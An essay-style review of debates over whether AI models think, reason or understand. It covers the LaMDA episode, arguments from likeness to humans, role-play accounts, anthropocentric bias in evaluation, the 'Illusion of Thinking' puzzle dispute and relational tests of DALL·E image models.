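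Posttraining weakens the evidence further, because developers can train a model to produce a character that says "I think." They could also train the same model to say that it is only a program, and that denial would be equally weak evidence.

Lemoine's questions also shaped the answers. In *The Model Is The Message*, an essay from the summer of 2022, Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who had helped to evaluate Lemoine's claims, describe a good deal of "follow the leader" in the transcripts, where Lemoine asks LaMDA about its hopes and fears and LaMDA responds with hopes and fears. A request could also easily change who the "I" in LaMDA's replies was supposed to be. For example, Lemoine complained that when LaMDA was asked for an impression of a Black man from Georgia, it produced a line about fried chicken and waffles, which he cited as evidence of bias.

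Bratton and Agüera y Arcas reject Lemoine's conclusion but don't think the ELIZA effect fully explains what happened. Unlike ELIZA, LaMDA composed new sentences to suit the person it was talking to. They think it must have been modelling what Lemoine believed about it, and that this may be a real kind of intelligence. How well the replies fitted Lemoine is better evidence than what the replies claimed, but a model could produce a well-fitting reply either by representing the listener's beliefs or by following the pattern of conversations in which one person humours another. The transcripts alone can't show which of these LaMDA did.

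### "Humans do that too"

Sceptics often object that language models only match patterns, make silly mistakes, or invent explanations for their answers. A common reply is that humans do that too. This is a good reply if the sceptic assumes that nothing with the flaw can think, because people have the flaw and still think. The sceptic then needs a different argument. But the reply does nothing to show that the model thinks. A thermostat with a loose wire also makes mistakes, and nobody concludes from this that it thinks.

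The reply also works only if people have the same flaw. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this on 142 people and 46 language models. They used short everyday scenarios with a blank and two options to fill it. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The better answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. People chose the better answer in 71% of cases overall, but details that should have made no difference often affected their choices. When coffee was on the table instead of soup, 79% chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

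The model that best matched people's answers, the fairly small Gemma-4-12b, scored 61% and had trouble with the same kinds of scenario as people (a correlation of 0.89). Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again later, and people even justified their wrong answers.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for the source of the likeness. A language model's attention mechanism consists of many small parts called heads. Some heads responded mostly to the structure of a scenario, such as whether something was north or south of Ali, and others mostly to its content, such as whether that thing was a painting or a mountain. When they switched off the content heads in Gemma, its answers became much less like people's. Switching off the structure heads made less difference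 than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models answer like people because they match patterns, and that people also rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

A sceptic could reply that the people who got the stew wrong weren't reasoning at that moment, and that what matters is their ability to stop and correct themselves. Studdiford and Lupyan agree that people have this ability. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) similarly argues that people fall for fallacies but can learn to recognize them, and that models still make errors which people with basic training usually avoid. This objection is better than "it only matches patterns" because researchers can measure the difference it describes. But Studdiford and Lupyan know of no evidence that training in formal problems helps people with everyday ones.

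The same study is also a reason for inflationists not to rely on likeness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, both better than the human average. Their answers were less like people's because the models avoided mistakes that people often made. If getting such problems right is evidence of reasoning, the models with more evidence of reasoning were less human-like in this study.

Emily Bender often hears a personal version of the reply, in which someone asks how anyone knows that *she* isn't just a stochastic parrot. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* (2024), she writes that she will no longer talk with people who won't take her humanity as given. That is reasonable, since people can discuss whether a model thinks without doubting that Bender does. But the question may also be a clumsy way of asking what she has that the model lacks. She and Koller answered that in 2020,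 when they said that people connect words with things outside language.

### The case for human-level intelligence

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment published in *Nature* on 2 February 2026 that, by the standards people apply to one another, AI already has human-level intelligence.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, sets out their case. They define general intelligence as competence across many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of working, or abilities beyond those of any human, since individual people lack most of these things too. They describe three levels of evidence. The first includes ordinary conversation, and the second includes gold-medal olympiad results and PhD-level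 problem solving. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judge that the leading models have already reached the first two levels, and so have done more than most people ever do to be called "intelligent".

Much of the argument made by Chen and his co-authors depends on treating people and machines alike. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes their observation that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. People judge one another by what they say and do, so Chen and his co-authors think it is unfair to demand more from a machine.

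The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments under that post. When he judges that another person is intelligent, he relies on their behavior and also on knowing that they have a human brain and presumably work much as he does. He compares this to recognizing fruit, where a glance is enough in an ordinary grocery store but not if people have been working hard to make convincing fakes. Considering how something came about isn't a bias, because its origin is evidence.

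Maudlin is right about this, and it weakens the appeal to fairness. The same answer can be better evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person than when it comes from a model. But it doesn't follow that a model's answers are no evidence at all, or that no performance could be enough. Maudlin's argument for that stronger conclusion relies on an imaginary look-up table much like Blockhead. When another commenter pressed him, he added that language models prove that an unintelligent system of practical size can also give good answers. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

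Chen and his co-authors also use a version of "humans do that too" to answer the objection that models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. They reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases. Elisa Freschi, another commenter on Daily Nous, objected that the errors differ, because a model simply picks the wrong statistical match and so makes mistakes no person would. She may be right, but people with unusual brain injuries also make mistakes no one else would, and a strange error need not show a lack of thought.

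*Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post, objects to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is made up of interrelated abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. This seems right, and it makes the comment's conclusion less dramatic. A model can have more of some of these abilities than most people and less of others, and a single verdict on "intelligence" hides those differences.

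### Comparisons with disabled people

Agüera y Arcas had made another argument from likeness in December 2021, in a blog post about whether language models understand people. As The Next Web quotes him, he argued that brains can learn from whatever senses they have, which should make people doubt whether any particular sense is essential to a concept. He was replying to the claim that a model can't have a concept such as pink because it has never seen anything. One of his examples was Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and wrote in 1929 that she had a color scheme of her own.

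Keller is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can have a concept of pink without seeing it. But she doesn't show that someone could have concepts with no senses at all, because she had touch, taste and smell, and a teacher who spelled words into her hand. Having concepts might require at least one sense even if it doesn't require any particular one.

The *Nature* comment makes a similar argument about bodies. It notes that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it, and concludes that intelligence doesn't depend on being able to move. Will Conner, also commenting on Daily Nous, replied that Hawking still had a body and acted on his own initiative. Conner added that people who think intelligence requires a body usually mean that it requires feedback from an environment, which Hawking had.

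Bender objects that such comparisons dehumanize the people they cite. She argues that Agüera y Arcas can't show that language models are like people with inner lives and relationships, and so ends up saying that blind and Deafblind people, because of their disability, are like something that is plainly not human. Her February 2026 lecture, which has the same title as her article, lists the *Nature* comment as a new case of the same argument, presumably because of the passage on Hawking.

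A comparison can be offensive and still prove its point, so this objection doesn't settle whether models understand. It is also a little unfair to the narrow version of the argument, in which Keller is a counterexample only if she undoubtedly understood what she wrote as well as anyone else. Bender's objection is stronger against the loose claim that a language model is like a Deafblind person, which mentions what Keller lacked and leaves out everything she had. That omission is insulting and also ruins the argument. Anyone who only wants to show that intelligence doesn't require movement can use an example that doesn't involve real people's disabilities, such as the *Nature* comment's disembodied alien who communicates by radio.

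### Models as actors

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests a position between believing what a chatbot says about itself and refusing to use mental terms at all, which is to think of the chatbot as playing a part. A hidden prompt describes a character, perhaps a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such a character plausibly would. The user's messages can change the part. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it was in love with him. The paper points out that the training text is full of love triangles, so the model had many examples of rejected lovers to imitate. On this view, Lemoine was talking to a character that his own questions had helped to create.

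Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, and the user tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, so many objects remain possible throughout the game. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, so it can't have been thinking of one object all along. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the chatbot's character. They call it "role-play all the way down", because the model never settles on a single character and has no true self underneath.

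They acknowledge that the problem in the game is easy to avoid by letting the model write down its object in text the user can't see. Many current models produce text before they answer, so the example may not apply to them. Their account was also mainly about base models, which haven't had the posttraining that makes one character much more stable.

Role play, like the facts about training, explains a model's claims about feelings better than it explains good reasoning. An actor can play a chess champion by making scripted moves, but an improviser who plays one against a real opponent and wins must have found winning moves somehow, and calling this role play doesn't explain how.

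### Shevlin's three frameworks

Shevlin compares three views by asking whether language models have mental states and whether users should talk as if they do. On the "mindless machines" view, models have no mental states and users should not talk as if they did. On the "mere roleplay" view, models have no mental states, but it is useful to talk as if they did, as people do with characters in a novel. This goes further than Shanahan and colleagues do, since they mostly recommend role play as a way of describing chatbots. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, models may have some simple mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to a limited degree.

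Like Grzankowski and colleagues, Shevlin doubts that a low-level description of a model rules out a mind. But he thinks the details of a mechanism matter more for some mental terms than for others. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet do well on tasks that most people solve by picturing an object rotating. We say they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery, because "imagery" refers to a particular way of doing them. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep". He calls belief and desire "shallow", because people usually attribute them from consistent behavior. Someone who never eats meat and campaigns against farming animals probably believes that eating meat is wrong, however her brain stores the belief.

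Shevlin's main objection to mere roleplay is that role play normally needs a player. A reader can predict what a character in a novel will do because an author with a mind worked out how that character would behave. If there is no mind behind the chatbot's character, something else has to explain why treating it as having beliefs and goals predicts its behavior so well. The model might be stitching together scraps of human writing, as in the Surrealist game where each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a small part of it. Shevlin thinks this explanation suits early models, whose tone and personality were inconsistent, but finds it less convincing for assistants that keep a stable character, take in new information, search the web and cooperate with other models.

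A stable character doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs, since posttraining could perhaps produce one without them. Shevlin says the answer depends on what a belief is. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably picks out real patterns in its behavior, and many models would qualify. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, beliefs need an internal structure whose parts a thinker can recombine into new thoughts, so a system could behave exactly like a believer without having any beliefs. Shevlin suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. A model's beliefs may cover almost any subject, unlike those of a chess computer, but many of them last only for one conversation, and giving one up causes no distress.

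If "thinking" is a shallow concept that means behaving as a thinker would, a model's human-like behavior is directly relevant to whether it thinks. But thinking could be a deeper concept that means working out an answer by a suitable process, and a model could closely resemble people in conversation without doing that.

### People as language models

The comparison can also change what people believe about themselves. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) is named after the biased belief that human minds work like large language models. People arrive at it by reasoning that if a language model can talk like a person, perhaps a person thinks like a language model. Capraro objects that similar output doesn't imply a similar process.

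Capraro suggests two ways the belief could spread. People may notice that models and humans produce similar language and assume that they are alike in other ways too. They may also pick up the vocabulary of AI and describe memory as "training data" or conversation as "next-token prediction", much as earlier generations described the mind as a machine or a computer. He worries that employers could then see workers as producers of text, and that teachers could mistake fluent answers for understanding. He presents these as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

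Some comparisons are fine by his standard. People do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and saying so isn't a bias. The mistake is to turn these partial similarities into a general theory of the mind that leaves out bodies, emotions, personal history and responsibility to other people.

Studdiford and Lupyan's study is harder to place. They don't rely on fluent language, and they found that activity in the models' content heads helped predict which scenarios people would get wrong, even after controlling for simpler measures such as how common the words were. But they could switch off parts of a model and not parts of a person, so their conclusion about people still rests on an inference from similar behavior. The models learned from human writing, in which stew is usually on a stove, so they could have picked up the error there without sharing whatever causes it in people.

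## Can judging models by human standards hide real reasoning?

Psychologists faced this question earlier with animals. In the 1890s the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it well enough. A dog that opens a garden gate may understand the latch, or it may have pushed its head through the bars until the latch happened to lift. Under the canon, we should prefer the second explanation. Deflationists reason similarly when they prefer to say that a model matches patterns rather than that it reasons.

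### Animal minds

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought scientists had guarded against imagining humanlike traits in animals but not against missing them. In *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997), he coined the word "anthropodenial" for blindness to humanlike traits in animals, or to animal-like traits in people. One of his examples is Binti Jua, a gorilla at a zoo near Chicago who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that she acted on a confused maternal instinct, since people had raised her and taught her parenting with a stuffed toy. De Waal replied that nobody explains away a person's rescue of a dog by pointing to how that person grew up. He also argued that if two closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to assume similar mental processes than a huge mental gap that opened up in a short stretch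 of evolution.

This last argument doesn't work for language models, which are not related to humans. But the complaint about double standards still applies, and so does de Waal's advice about how to use a comparison with humans. He wanted researchers to treat the likeness as a source of hypotheses, so that someone who suspects a chimpanzee of deceiving others works out what would demonstrate deception and then looks for it. He warned against trusting the likeness blindly, because a grinning rhesus monkey looks happy to a visitor but is signalling submission. Not everyone thought he followed his own advice. Smits, in *Assessing Frans de Waal’s Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, accuses him of replacing one dogma with another.

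The philosopher Cameron Buckner noticed that these comparisons often use an imaginary human. He calls the mistake "anthropofabulation", defining a mental ability by the human case while exaggerating how good humans are at it. A researcher might say that an ape doesn't really understand something because it can be fooled, even though people can be fooled too. Ordinary human reasoning includes mistakes like those some people made on the question about Ali's stew.

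### Failing a test despite having the ability

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two ways of being unfair to language models. One, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model must lack an ability if it fails a test of that ability. Psychologists distinguish performance, or how well a system does on a task, from competence, which Millière and Rathkopf define as the computational capacity to succeed under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. They think people who test language models watch for the first problem but overlook the second.

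To test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to answer 1 or 2, depending on which is better English. Or she could skip the question and measure the probability the model assigns to each sentence. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods and found that the second gave different and often better results. To answer the question, the model has to track agreement, understand a request to judge sentences, and turn its judgment into a number. Young children, similarly, speak grammatically for years before they can say what is wrong with a sentence. Millière and Rathkopf call demands like the last two auxiliary because they lower performance and are conceptually separate from the ability being tested.

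Testing whether a model prefers "child has" to "child have" can be too easy, because "child has" is more common and a program that only counted neighboring words would pass. Sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses are harder, because more words separate the subject from its verb. One team found that people did better than models on such sentences. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

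Limiting a model's computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as a researcher chooses before it answers. The model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars. After a few rounds it favored "jars", which makes no sense, but after more rounds, with no retraining, it favored "glow sticks". A researcher who allowed only a few rounds would have recorded a failure of common sense.

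### Succeeding by an unfamiliar method

Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a model's success because the model didn't achieve it the way a person would. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small network that shows what is wrong with this.

The network did modular addition, which is the arithmetic of clocks. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. Nanda's clock had 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible sums. The network trained on about 30% of them and eventually got almost all the others right, so it can't simply have memorized the answers.

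It turned out to be using trigonometry. The network represents each number as an angle, by its sine and cosine. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. The network then combines the two angles with formulas that many people learn at school:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270 and 150 degrees, these give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87, which correspond to 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the computed angle. Two o'clock scores 1, one and three o'clock score about 0.87, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

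With 113 hours, neighboring answers are only about 3 degrees apart, so those next to the right answer score almost as high. To separate them, the network runs the calculation on five clocks at once, each with a hand that moves a different amount per hour. A wrong answer that comes close on one clock is usually far off on another, and only the right answer scores 1 on all five. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these clocks, the network's errors rose sharply.

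No child adds like this. But the method is general, since it works for sums the network has never seen, and Millière and Rathkopf think that this is what should count. An enormous table of memorized sums would fail by their standard because it couldn't deal with a new one. So they aren't saying that the process is irrelevant, only that it doesn't have to be ours. (Claude's method of addition isn't quite the school one either.)

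The same network also illustrates auxiliary oversight. Early in training it memorized its examples, and the memorized answers kept interfering after the trigonometric method had formed, until further training removed them. While they interfered, anyone looking only at the network's test scores would have thought it had no general method. Doing one kind of sum doesn't make the network a thinker, but it does show that a strange method can be a good one. Researchers still have to find out whether a given language model has good methods for anything harder.

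### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when six researchers at Apple published a paper on "reasoning models", which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. There are three pegs.
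- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning traces, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size and a limit of 64,000 tokens. The models without traces did as well or better on easy puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, although most were still well under the token limit.

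Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems. Besides the collapse, they noted that Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. They suspected that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web. That would fit the hypothesis that the models match new problems to old ones.

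### Long answers and impossible puzzles

Critics first objected to the length of the answers. To move a stack of n discs, a player must move the n − 1 smaller discs out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 discs back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which makes 2^n − 1 moves in all. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, a 99% chance of getting each move right, and shows how the chance of a perfect answer shrinks as the number of moves grows.

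| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistake at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

With 64,000 tokens, no model could have written out the answer for 15 discs, however well it understood the puzzle. But Lawsen admits that the collapse came at around eight discs, where the list takes up a small part of that space, and argues that models stop early because they expect the list to get too long. One wrote that the pattern continues, "but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy, though a footnote notes that there were too few trials for firm statistics.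 Such a program is a standard exercise for computing students, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answers explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. The model still had trouble at around eight discs, which suggests that length was not the whole problem. Two copies of the model working together began to struggle at four discs, often moving them back and forth without breaking any rules.

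Critics correctly pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these from their revised paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, but replied that the models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs onwards anyway. Yet when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini only solvable versions, it easily solved puzzles with three pairs and a boat for two, and even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few ways to succeed. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and part of the reported collapse was due to the unsolvable puzzles rather than the models.

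### When the models were given the method

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy didn't improve and still collapsed at about the same point. They found this striking because following a method should take much less work than discovering one. Critics answered that the models probably knew the algorithm already, so providing it didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which they thought models would know less well, and got the same result.

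This is good evidence that the models couldn't carry out a long procedure reliably. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't reason, because finding the method doesn't seem to have been their problem. As the table shows, a system that gets 99% of its moves right will usually solve the puzzle with five discs but hardly ever with eight. Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight discs the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255, long before space ran out. That counts against the explanation from length, but occasional slips would also produce early mistakes. Random token selection can't explain all the slips, since DeepSeek-R1 did no better when the researchers turned the randomness off. If slips were equally likely at every move, the number of discs shouldn't affect when the first one comes. Yet Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten discs and fewer than 50 with twelve.

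In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs. He replies that this is why people invented computers. That is a fair complaint about a product, but it changes the standard. If failing at eight discs shows that a system can't reason, then many people can't reason either.

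The suddenness of the collapse can't show whether a model is following an algorithm or relying on shallow tricks. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report sudden drops across nine puzzles, with GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro among the models. They expected a system that really follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, so they took an abrupt drop as a sign of shallow tricks. But by their own formula, a system that gets each step right with probability p solves a puzzle of 2^n − 1 steps with a probability of about p^(2^n − 1), which also drops abruptly as n grows.

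Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, turned the idea of accumulated slips into something testable. They suppose that a model's attention is always slightly off, that these errors add up over a long task, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions it simplifies to

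accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. A model that hardly ever fails on short tasks can therefore fail on most long ones without any change in how it works.

They tried this on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they relabelled the discs at random so that the models couldn't recite a remembered solution, and supplied a simple rule for which disc to move. For move 6, the model writes 6 in binary as 110, finds the last 1 in the second place from the right, and moves the second disc. Accuracy still collapsed, and it followed the curve. The fit alone isn't decisive, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves. A remedy suggested by the account provides stronger evidence. When prompted to label each digit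 in a multiplication, which should make it easier to attend to the right one, Gemini 2.5 Flash outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro working without labels. The formula failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli guessed that Pro was switching between methods, and the formula fitted once they made Pro use only one.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that writes no long reasoning trace. In each call, the model received only the strategy, the current position and the last move, and had to produce the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 tries and always makes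 the same mistake, that mistake wins about once in a billion votes. The model's error rate per move also stayed stable as the number of discs grew. But the prompt supplied the strategy and a program passed the position from one call to the next, so the result is weak evidence about whether GPT-4.1 mini could have planned anything itself.

### Newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini are now old models, and later ones do better on related tasks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on block-stacking problems closely related to Blocks World, and still did well when the researchers disguised them. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), models had to link long chains of equivalences, such as A with B and B with C. GPT-5 mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 made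 errors on only about 1% of the large problems, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without a reasoning trace struggled with more than one link.

But the collapse hasn't gone away. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to reconstruct a hidden logical formula term by term. At each step, the model saw the terms found so far and 32 examples, and had to work out the next term. It did this by calculating what the known terms contributed to each example and cancelling that out, so later steps took more work but no new idea. With 15 known terms, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 got 10 out of 10 right and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 got 6. With 127 known terms, each got 3 out of 100.

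When they could write and run code, the same models scored 50 and 49 out of 50 at 127 terms. Shojaee and colleagues object to tools in such tests, comparing their use to a student using software in an exam on integration. The comparison fits less well here, because these models wrote the software themselves for a randomly generated problem and had to understand what to calculate. Koplow and colleagues also let two smaller models write a working program, then stopped them from running it on the next step. Although the models could still see the program and had three chances to revise, they did about as well as guessing. So the smaller models could state a method that they couldn't carry out by hand. A person who is good at algebra but has no paper is in a similar position, though few people would depend on paper as much.

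### Telling an excuse from an explanation

When a model fails a test, someone who believes it can reason can always name something that got in its way, because competence is defined as success "under ideal conditions" and conditions are never ideal in every way. One team found that language models could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Another team found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and doubted that they could reason by analogy. The first team replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models are bad at. That may well be right. But if the models had also failed a version without counting, a defender could have blamed something else, and if such excuses continued, no result could count against the claim that models reason by analogy. Grzankowski and colleagues found the same fault in the claim "it only predicts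 the next word".

Each explanation of a model's failure leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong. If the model failed because of counting, it should do badly on other tasks that need counting and well on analogies that don't. If the cause was length, shorter answers should help, but with eight discs they didn't help enough. If the cause was that the puzzles were impossible, the model should succeed on possible ones, and Gemini mostly did. People who defend a model should make their prediction before seeing the result and say what result would change their mind.

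The help also must not supply the ability being tested. Researchers can check this by giving the same help to a system that everyone agrees lacks the ability. If a program that only counts neighboring words passes the easier grammar test, passing that test doesn't show that a language model has learned grammar. Similarly, if the prompt gives the strategy for the 20-disc puzzle, solving the puzzle is evidence that a model can follow a strategy, but not that it can find one.

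Researchers can also look inside the model, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct way to settle whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. They warn that researchers may find a structure that looks like the right method but contributes little to the model's behavior. To guard against this, researchers can remove the structure and see whether the answers get worse, as Nanda and colleagues did with their clocks. This is much harder to do in a large language model, or in an image model that draws a hand with six fingers. Where nobody can do it yet, anyone defending the model has only the behavioral tests. If a model keeps failing on short, solvable problems with clear instructions and enough room to work, and no proposed remedy helps, the reasonable conclusion is that it lacks the ability.

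## What do human-like figures in generated pictures show about image models?

In January 2021, OpenAI introduced DALL·E, an early image model, with pictures of "a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog". DALL·E drew the daikon, a long white radish, as a small person out for a walk. Dazed's *This AI will turn your wildest descriptions into actual images* (2021) described the model's pictures as "cute and bizarre". The software developer Simon Willison (2021) found them astonishing and wrote that the radish prompt "generates exactly that".

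The radish is human-like because the caption described a vegetable doing human things, and OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) lists "anthropomorphized versions of animals and objects" among the things the model could draw. A viewer who takes the picture as a sign that DALL·E has an imagination is anthropomorphizing the model as well. The radish's charm is not a reason to credit the model with imagination, since any system that had learned the style of enough picture books would draw charming radishes. The way the parts of the picture fit together might be a better reason.

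### What the radish picture requires

The caption doesn't say where the tutu goes or what holds the lead, and a radish has no waist or hands. DALL·E had to put the tutu somewhere sensible on the radish, not on the dog, and run the lead from the radish to the dog. Few if any pictures in its training data can have shown this scene, so it probably didn't copy one. OpenAI illustrates the general problem with a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants. A model has to draw all four garments and give each one the right color. Researchers call the ability to build a whole from its parts and their relations "compositionality".

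But DALL·E could have drawn the radish correctly without working out from the caption who was walking whom. Picture books often show vegetables with arms and legs, a tutu usually goes around the middle of whatever is standing upright, and the dog is nearly always the one on the lead. A model that put everything in its usual place would draw the right picture. "A dog in a tutu walking a baby daikon radish" would be a harder test, because the usual arrangement would be wrong.

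DALL·E made 512 pictures for each caption, and OpenAI kept the 32 that scored highest on CLIP, a separate network that rates how well a picture matches a caption. OpenAI's staff then chose some of the most prominent ones by hand. Even if only one picture in 100 had been right, the 512 would have had a 99.4% chance of including at least one right picture. The best radish therefore shows that DALL·E could produce such a picture, but not how often it did.

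OpenAI reported that DALL·E's success rate fell sharply as captions mentioned more objects, and that rewording a caption without changing its meaning often resulted in no correct pictures. The second finding is evidence against the view that DALL·E understood its captions, because someone who understands a sentence can usually understand a paraphrase of it.

### Tests of relations

OpenAI's next model, DALL-E 2, drew far better pictures. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave it 14 captions they expected to be hard, and it drew ten pictures for each. For five captions, at least one picture was completely right, but no caption produced ten right pictures. One caption described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumps over it. Every picture had a donkey, a cat, a rope and some creature with many legs, but none got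 more than one of the relations right. DALL-E 2 also drew a bare maple tree for a scene in January, although the caption didn't mention leaves. It seemed to be good at depicting what things look like but poor at depicting how they interact.

Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, ran a more systematic test. They chose 15 basic relations: eight physical ones, such as "in" and "under", and seven involving an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". They combined each relation with five random pairs of objects or characters to make 75 prompts, such as "a box on a knife". DALL-E 2 drew 18 pictures for each prompt, or 1,350 pictures, and 169 people picked out those that matched. On average, people accepted a picture 22.2% of the time, with 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for those involving an agent. People may have been generous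 about "helping", since a robot touching another robot could be helping it.

The results also varied a lot within a single relation. People accepted 87% of the pictures of a child touching a bowl, but only 11% of those of a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman inferred that it got the spoon in the cup right because it had seen many spoons in cups, not because it had learned what "in" means. They also mention the radish, and say that compositionality requires a grasp of the rules that relate things as well as the ability to join unfamiliar ones together.

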